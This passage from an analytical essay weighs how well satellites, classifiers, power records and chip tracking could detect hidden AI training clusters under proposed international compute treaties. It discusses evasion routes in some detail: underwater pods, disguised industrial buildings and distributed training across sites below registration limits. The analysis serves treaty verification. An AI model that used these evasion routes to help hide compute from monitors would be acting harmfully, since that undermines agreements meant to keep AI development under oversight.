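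SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images often reveal a data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. The company gives no error rates. It also promises continuous monitoring regardless of weather, which is not credible, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared and SatVu did not launch its second satellite until two months later.

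The Rockdale image also shows that bitcoin machines give off heat, which makes AI data centers harder to identify. A thermal image could show that a mining site was running, but not that its machines were mining bitcoin rather than running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

Thermal images may be more useful for showing that a site is idle. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, another company that sells monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not operating. Counting the cooling units alone would have overstated the capacity in use.

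A government hiding a cluster could refuse drones access to local airspace. Satellites do not need permission, but at a resolution of 3.5 metres, a small chiller would cover only a few pixels.

### Searching with software

Analysts might have to examine images of a whole country to find an unreported site. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier to help with this. The program learns from labelled pictures to recognise data centers.

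Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in Clymer's test. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

The result for large sites is encouraging, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were tested or what images Clymer used for training. Even a perfect score on 50 sites would rule out only detection rates below about 94%. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a program could find every data center by flagging every building.

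The 10-megawatt boundary is approximate, because the test included no sites between 3.2 megawatts, the size of the largest one missed, and 10 megawatts. Four misses do not prove that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that detects half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time.

Small sites should be harder to find, though, because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A row of cooling towers stands out beside a building of 2,000 square metres, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

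*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, which used 18,756 free satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres. Each image covers a 600-metre square and shows a place such as an airport, power plant or data center. The researchers adapted seven existing AI models to sort the images by type of facility. They divided the world into blocks 200 kilometres wide and used separate blocks for training and testing, to keep the models from benefiting from familiar surroundings.

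They scored each model with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the share of data centers that the model finds, and P is the share of its "data center" labels that are correct. The best model scored 77.6% on data centers, compared with 85.3% on airports. If P and R were equal, the model missed about 22 of every 100 data centers, and about 22 of every 100 images it labelled as data centers showed something else.

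A national search would be harder than this test. Guthrie and colleagues centred every image on a known piece of infrastructure, and they had no category for warehouses, factories or offices. A real search would cover huge numbers of such buildings and very few data centers, so a much larger share of the hits would be wrong. Sharper images would help by letting analysts count the fans, but such images cost more and cover less ground.

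### False alarms among 100,000 buildings

Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, one of which contains a hidden AI cluster. If a classifier finds the cluster but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and a flagged building chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance of being the right one.

The classifier would also correctly flag lawful data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Companies have built many more since. Scher and Thiergart think searchers are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from others in satellite images, so they would need a list of declared sites to compare with the sites the classifier flags.

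Each remaining hit needs a second source, and the cheapest may be a sharper image. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so 1,000 images would cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. Analysts could use these images to rule out many warehouses, which have trucks and loading areas around the edges instead of cooling equipment.

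Electricity records could reduce the list further. If 5% of the 1,000 innocent buildings also had suspicious electricity records, 50 would remain. But buildings with a lot of cooling equipment also tend to use a lot of electricity, so the two sources would wrongly flag some of the same buildings. If 40% had suspicious records, 400 would remain.

Requiring two sources to agree also means missing more real clusters. If each source has an independent 80% chance of exposing a cluster, both will do so only 64% of the time. A government would have to decide whether missing a cluster was worse than investigating more innocent owners.

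Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could not visit hundreds of buildings if each visit took months to negotiate, as the one to Kumchang-ri did. They would need a short list of sites, or a treaty that let them in quickly.

### Why nuclear classifiers have less to learn from

Elliott, Shields and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried a similar approach on nuclear sites in *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (2022). They started with 338 reactors and ended up with 242 usable sites. They trained a neural network to distinguish reactors from hydroelectric dams, gas-fired power stations and electrical substations. It recognised reactors 98% of the time and otherwise mistook them for substations or dams.

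The researchers hoped eventually to detect undeclared facilities, but they trained the network on known nuclear power stations. It might well have missed the reactor at al-Kibar, which was disguised to look like something else.

Elliott and colleagues list scarce data among the main challenges. Outsiders have found only a handful of secret nuclear plants, including a tunnel at Fordow, buried halls at Natanz and a factory-like building at Kangson. A classifier could memorise these few examples without learning anything that helps it recognise others.

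Data centers offer many more training examples than nuclear facilities do. When Guthrie and colleagues cut their training set to 30% of its original size, the best model's average score across all types of facility fell only from 57.9% to 52.5%, though the smaller set still had around 4,000 images.

People can sometimes recognize a possible nuclear facility from a single earlier example, as the IAEA did when it noticed that a new building at Yongbyon resembled the one at Kangson. But the agency was already watching Yongbyon closely.

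The Idaho researchers also tested software that compares two images of the same place to find changes. This could help searchers spot new construction, but it also picks up irrelevant changes. In images of the McGuire nuclear power station taken eleven days apart, the differences included clouds and cars.

### Sites that were not trying to hide

The owners of nearly all the data centers in these tests were not trying to hide them from satellites, though some wanted commercial secrecy. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that developers often use obscure holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. This can hide who owns a project, but it doesn't disguise the building or its cooling equipment.

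Epoch AI's analysts also relied heavily on public records. They searched Madison County because they had read that Amazon was there, much as US analysts searched the Dair Alzour region after other sources had pointed to it. Epoch AI's success shows that satellite images can help find a data center's exact location once the county is known. It is much weaker evidence that the analysts would have found the same buildings in a country that published no permits and allowed no reporting on data centers.

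A better test would give analysts images of a large region but no news or permits, then compare what they found with a complete list of the region's data centers. The region would need to include small sites and many ordinary buildings. The test would then give a detection rate for each size of site, and a measured false-alarm rate to replace the assumed 1%.

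## How well a large AI cluster could be concealed

Analysts could recognise a diffusion plant from its power supply and heat, while a small centrifuge plant can pass for an ordinary workshop. A hidden AI cluster could resemble either, depending mainly on how many chips it has. The size of cluster that searchers need to look for depends on what an agreement forbids.

### Three sizes of cluster

The amount of computation in a training run is

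operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a run uses 40% of that speed and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The table gives the total operations and power draw for three sizes of cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Operations in 100 days | Limits on total computation exceeded |
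|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3.5 × 10^24 | A ban at 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 to 15 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Also a ban and two licensing thresholds at 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 | 3.5 × 10^26 | No others, since the remaining two bans begin at 10^27 |

These limits come from four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets the ban at 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence for runs above 10^25 and ban those above 10^27. The largest cluster in the table would need about 290 days to reach 10^27.

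Miotti and Aguirre would also limit a cluster's speed, Miotti to 10^19 operations a second and Aguirre to 10^20. Those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed. A speed limit makes the searchers' work easier, because a cluster above it breaks the rule whatever it is computing. Under a limit on total computation, searchers who found the building would still have to show what the chips had done.

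The table's figures are approximate. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *STACK Infrastructure NVA02* (2025) describes a Virginia site with 61,000 H100-equivalents on 85 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each before cooling, which is near the top of the range. The computation could also be higher. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the example assumes. Doubling the totals would not push any of the three clusters past another limit.

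### Diffusion plant or centrifuge plant?

The 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow would have drawn only 0.6 megawatts, even at 200 watts each. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would give off about twice as much heat as Fordow. A cluster of 100,000 would draw nearly as much power as Tarmiya's substation could supply, and about a third as much as the power station beside the Soviet diffusion plant near Tomsk.

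The smallest cluster draws about as much power as a centrifuge plant, and the largest about as much as a diffusion plant. An analyst who found one of the Soviet Union's few diffusion plants had little else to confuse it with, but the world has hundreds of lawful data centers above 10 megawatts. A large hidden cluster would be easy to see but hard to distinguish from the lawful ones, much as Tarmiya was visible but misidentified.

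An agreement can make small clusters matter less. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under that plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China would let each other verify large AI projects, and a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would hardly matter under such a deal, but it could break the stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

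Rodriguez and Cox also report that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare. The remaining 1% would be about 200,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, enough for two clusters of the largest size in the table.

### Detection limits by size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no effort to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment is ordinary, their power draw matches that of many other businesses, and fewer people know about them.

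The evidence for putting the boundary at 10,000 is thin. It comes from one open analysis, Clymer's image classifier, which missed all four small sites in its test. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

They are less confident about owners who try to hide their clusters. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say that how much concealment could achieve is very uncertain and that researchers have hardly studied it.

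Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be for checking another country's clusters.

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | Not |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | Not | Not |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |
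| Spies and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

The ratings for satellites and power drop at about the size that Koopmanschap and Barten identify. But the ratings are the treaty drafters' judgements, and some seem too high. A whistleblower programme is unlikely to be as useful against 100 chips as against 100,000, because far fewer people would have anything to report. Inspections can work for clusters of any size, but only once inspectors have a location.

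The rating for power monitoring also depends on who holds the records, because a government hiding a cluster would not hand over its utilities' data. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centers stand out because their demand stays nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cold stores have flat demand too.

A site that generated its own electricity would not appear in those records. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so secret generation on that scale may be possible. But generating electricity on site would add to the heat the site releases. A generator that turned 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would give off 150 megawatts of waste heat while supplying 100 megawatts to the chips, so the site would release 250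 megawatts of heat in total.

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Assuming faster chips than in the example above, they calculate that a cluster of 1,000 would reach the banned level in about 12 days, one of 100 in 117 days, and one of 16 in two years. Each deadline therefore falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first finish a banned run, which leaves almost no time to find an owner who fails to register.

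### Under water

Baker and colleagues warned that underwater data centers would be hard to find through inspections and satellite images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether anyone could train a frontier model in one, using a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents as the test case.

Companies have built underwater data centers, but only small ones. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and contained no graphics processors. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial modules off Hainan. The cluster in the study by Teague and colleagues would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much as Microsoft's cylinder. They assume 75 to 100 pods of about 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No one has independently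 verified a fully submerged pod that draws that much power.

Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea cluster, because submarine cables already carry much larger loads and seawater removes heat well. The main obstacle is repairs, because technicians in large AI clusters constantly have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed links. The servers Microsoft ran in an underwater cylinder failed at only about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land, but nobody could fix the ones that broke until the cylinder was raised. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could overcome the repair problem, at great cost and with long delays, and only if it cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

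Such a cluster would be hard to find once it was running, because in most open coastal water its heat would be masked by natural variation in sea-surface temperature of about 0.3 to 0.5°C. But Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts would warm the surface of a calm lake or sheltered inlet by about 0.7°C, and by as much as 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer of water mixes.

Underwater microphones might do slightly better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a sensor 5 to 20 kilometres away could probably pick that up. To get that close, searchers would generally have to place sensors inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so the sound alone would be weak evidence of a hidden cluster. The NSA faced a similar problem when it listened for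 centrifuges. A small underwater vehicle could image the pods with sonar, but Teague and colleagues think a treaty would have to expressly authorise such surveys.

The best chance of detecting the cluster is during construction. Building the pods takes much the same skill as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and their shipyards are large and well known. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables this cluster would need. Those ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped broadcasting. Repair vessels would also have to keep coming back. But if a state laid the cable before monitoring began, or as part of what looked like ordinary commercial work, observers might see nothing unusual.

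### Underground sites and ordinary factories

Teague and colleagues think underwater sites are a less likely route to evasion than underground ones, and that a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest to set up. Technicians can reach the chips in an underground site or a disguised building, and constructing either attracts less attention than a fleet of cable ships. Both may be easier to detect once they are running.

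That ranking seems plausible, but Teague and colleagues support it much less fully than their findings about the sea. They calculated heat, sound and detection ranges for underwater clusters but made no similar estimates for the alternatives.

Outsiders can notice a tunnel years before they learn its purpose, as they did in Iran, and Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else. But a large cluster would have to get rid of far more heat than Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Carrying 100 megawatts out of a mountain takes about 2.4 tonnes of water per second, or more than 8,000 cubic metres of air per second, if the water or air warms by 10°C. Fordow, at 0.6 megawatts, would have needed about 50 cubic metres of air per second. Analysts could look for the vents or pipes that a large cluster would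 need, though a cluster of 1,000 chips would differ little from Fordow in heat output.

Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center already runs on buried transmission lines, because satellite images would have shown the digging. However, Iraq did supply its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya through an underground line.

To find disguised sites, Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter in case it has been turned into a data center. There are few enough smelters to make this practical, but it would not be practical for buildings that use one megawatt, which are far more numerous.

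Baker and colleagues propose two other checks. Inspectors could make sure that declared data centers have no hidden rooms with extra chips. They could also ask suppliers for their records, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. These records might reveal a site that looked ordinary from outside, just as shipping documents revealed the barite that Syria bought.

### More computation from less power

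Observers detect power use and cooling, but an agreement limits computation or, indirectly, what a model can do. A given model needs less power each year, so a detection limit in megawatts becomes less useful over time.

Better chips allow more computing with the same power. Google's Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. If so, 10 megawatts would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents there, up from 8,400 now.

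Better algorithms have an even larger effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Each year, searchers would have to find clusters a third the size of those they looked for the year before to stay equally sure of what hidden models can do. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

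If chips improved at the rate projected for Omaha and algorithms kept to their past trend, the power needed for a given model would fall about fivefold a year. In just under three years, a project that needs 100 megawatts today would need one megawatt. Its power use would fall from the scale of a diffusion plant to that of a centrifuge plant in about the time it took the United States to identify Fordow.

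An agreement could slow this down. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, has modelled a world in which the treaty reduces software progress to 50% a year and hardware progress to 6%. If power efficiency also improved by 6% a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about ten years.

The treaty would slow algorithmic progress by banning some research, but searchers could not enforce that ban by looking for buildings. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to learn which ones work, and those clusters are easier to detect.

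### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also train one model at many sites, each too small to notice. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly over very fast links, so developers put them in one building. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends a compressed summary of the changes. The network averages the summaries, and every site continues from the result.

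Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator at MIRI to estimate what a well-funded developer could train in two years using only sites below the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It starts with the raw computation and subtracts what the network wastes:

useful computation = raw computation × efficiency

Efficiency falls when sites exchange results less often, when they compress what they send, and when the copies of the model drift apart. Drift causes the largest loss in most of the modelled runs, and it grows with the number of copies.

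Rahman finds that such a network could exceed every compute threshold in current law and the limit in his colleagues' treaty. At 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, the network would cost about three times as much as a single cluster. At 10^26, the level in California's law, it would need thousands of sites and billions of dollars.

The finding is well supported near the bottom of that range and speculative near the top. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the treaty's limit. Most of the experiments behind the efficiency figures used at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. He also assumes the developer has enough training data and no site falls behind. But the largest run worked better than his simulator predicted, so he may have underestimated the method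 in other respects.

No single site in the network would give off enough heat or draw enough power to stand out. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help either, since most traffic is encrypted and the network would send only modest amounts. The network's total size would expose it, because it wastes computation and so needs more chips than a single cluster. Someone has to buy, install and repair those chips in many places.

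If a cluster were split across many sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being exposed, searchers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 sites and would almost certainly find one of 1,000. A. Q. Khan's network had the same weakness, since every added supplier was another possible informant. But finding one site would not necessarily prove a violation, because a small group of chips is lawful and its owner could deny any connection to others. Inspectors would still have to trace its links to the other sites.

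MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post about the same research, announced a change to the institute's draft treaty. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sites with less memory can hold only smaller models, so a network would need about five times as many sites.

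The post is more optimistic about detection than the paper. It says the memory rule would nearly double the cost of evasion and that a secret network would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Rahman's paper puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and chip registries as only moderately effective against states, but he expects all the methods together to make such networks detectable again. The paper is the better guide, and by its account a determined government has a fair chance of evading any one method.

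### Heat, repairs and the supply of chips

AI clusters produce much more heat for their size than centrifuge plants do, which is one of the features that make them easier to find. They give off this heat throughout a run, so thermal satellites have weeks or months to get a cloudless view. Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside, to become less practical as each square metre of floor uses more power. Denser chips therefore make buildings smaller but their cooling harder to disguise.

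Repairs require people and parts, which can reveal a cluster. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour and a cluster of 1,000 one every two days. Not every interruption needs a technician or a spare part, but the largest cluster would probably need staff on site around the clock, while a few people could look after the smallest. Repairs, like heat, are therefore most revealing for large clusters, which are already the easiest to find.

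Tracking the supply of chips is the inspectors' only advantage that does not weaken as clusters get smaller. So few companies make advanced AI chips that inspectors could follow every new one from the factory and notice if 1,000 went missing, which no satellite could do.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this advantage could also weaken. If better algorithms let developers use simpler chips, a smaller factory might be enough, and a state might be able to build one in secret. Even then, they expect the factory to be larger and easier to detect than the clusters it supplied. Searchers might therefore do better to look for the factory, as Kemp proposed looking for the plant that makes uranium gas instead of the centrifuges that use it.
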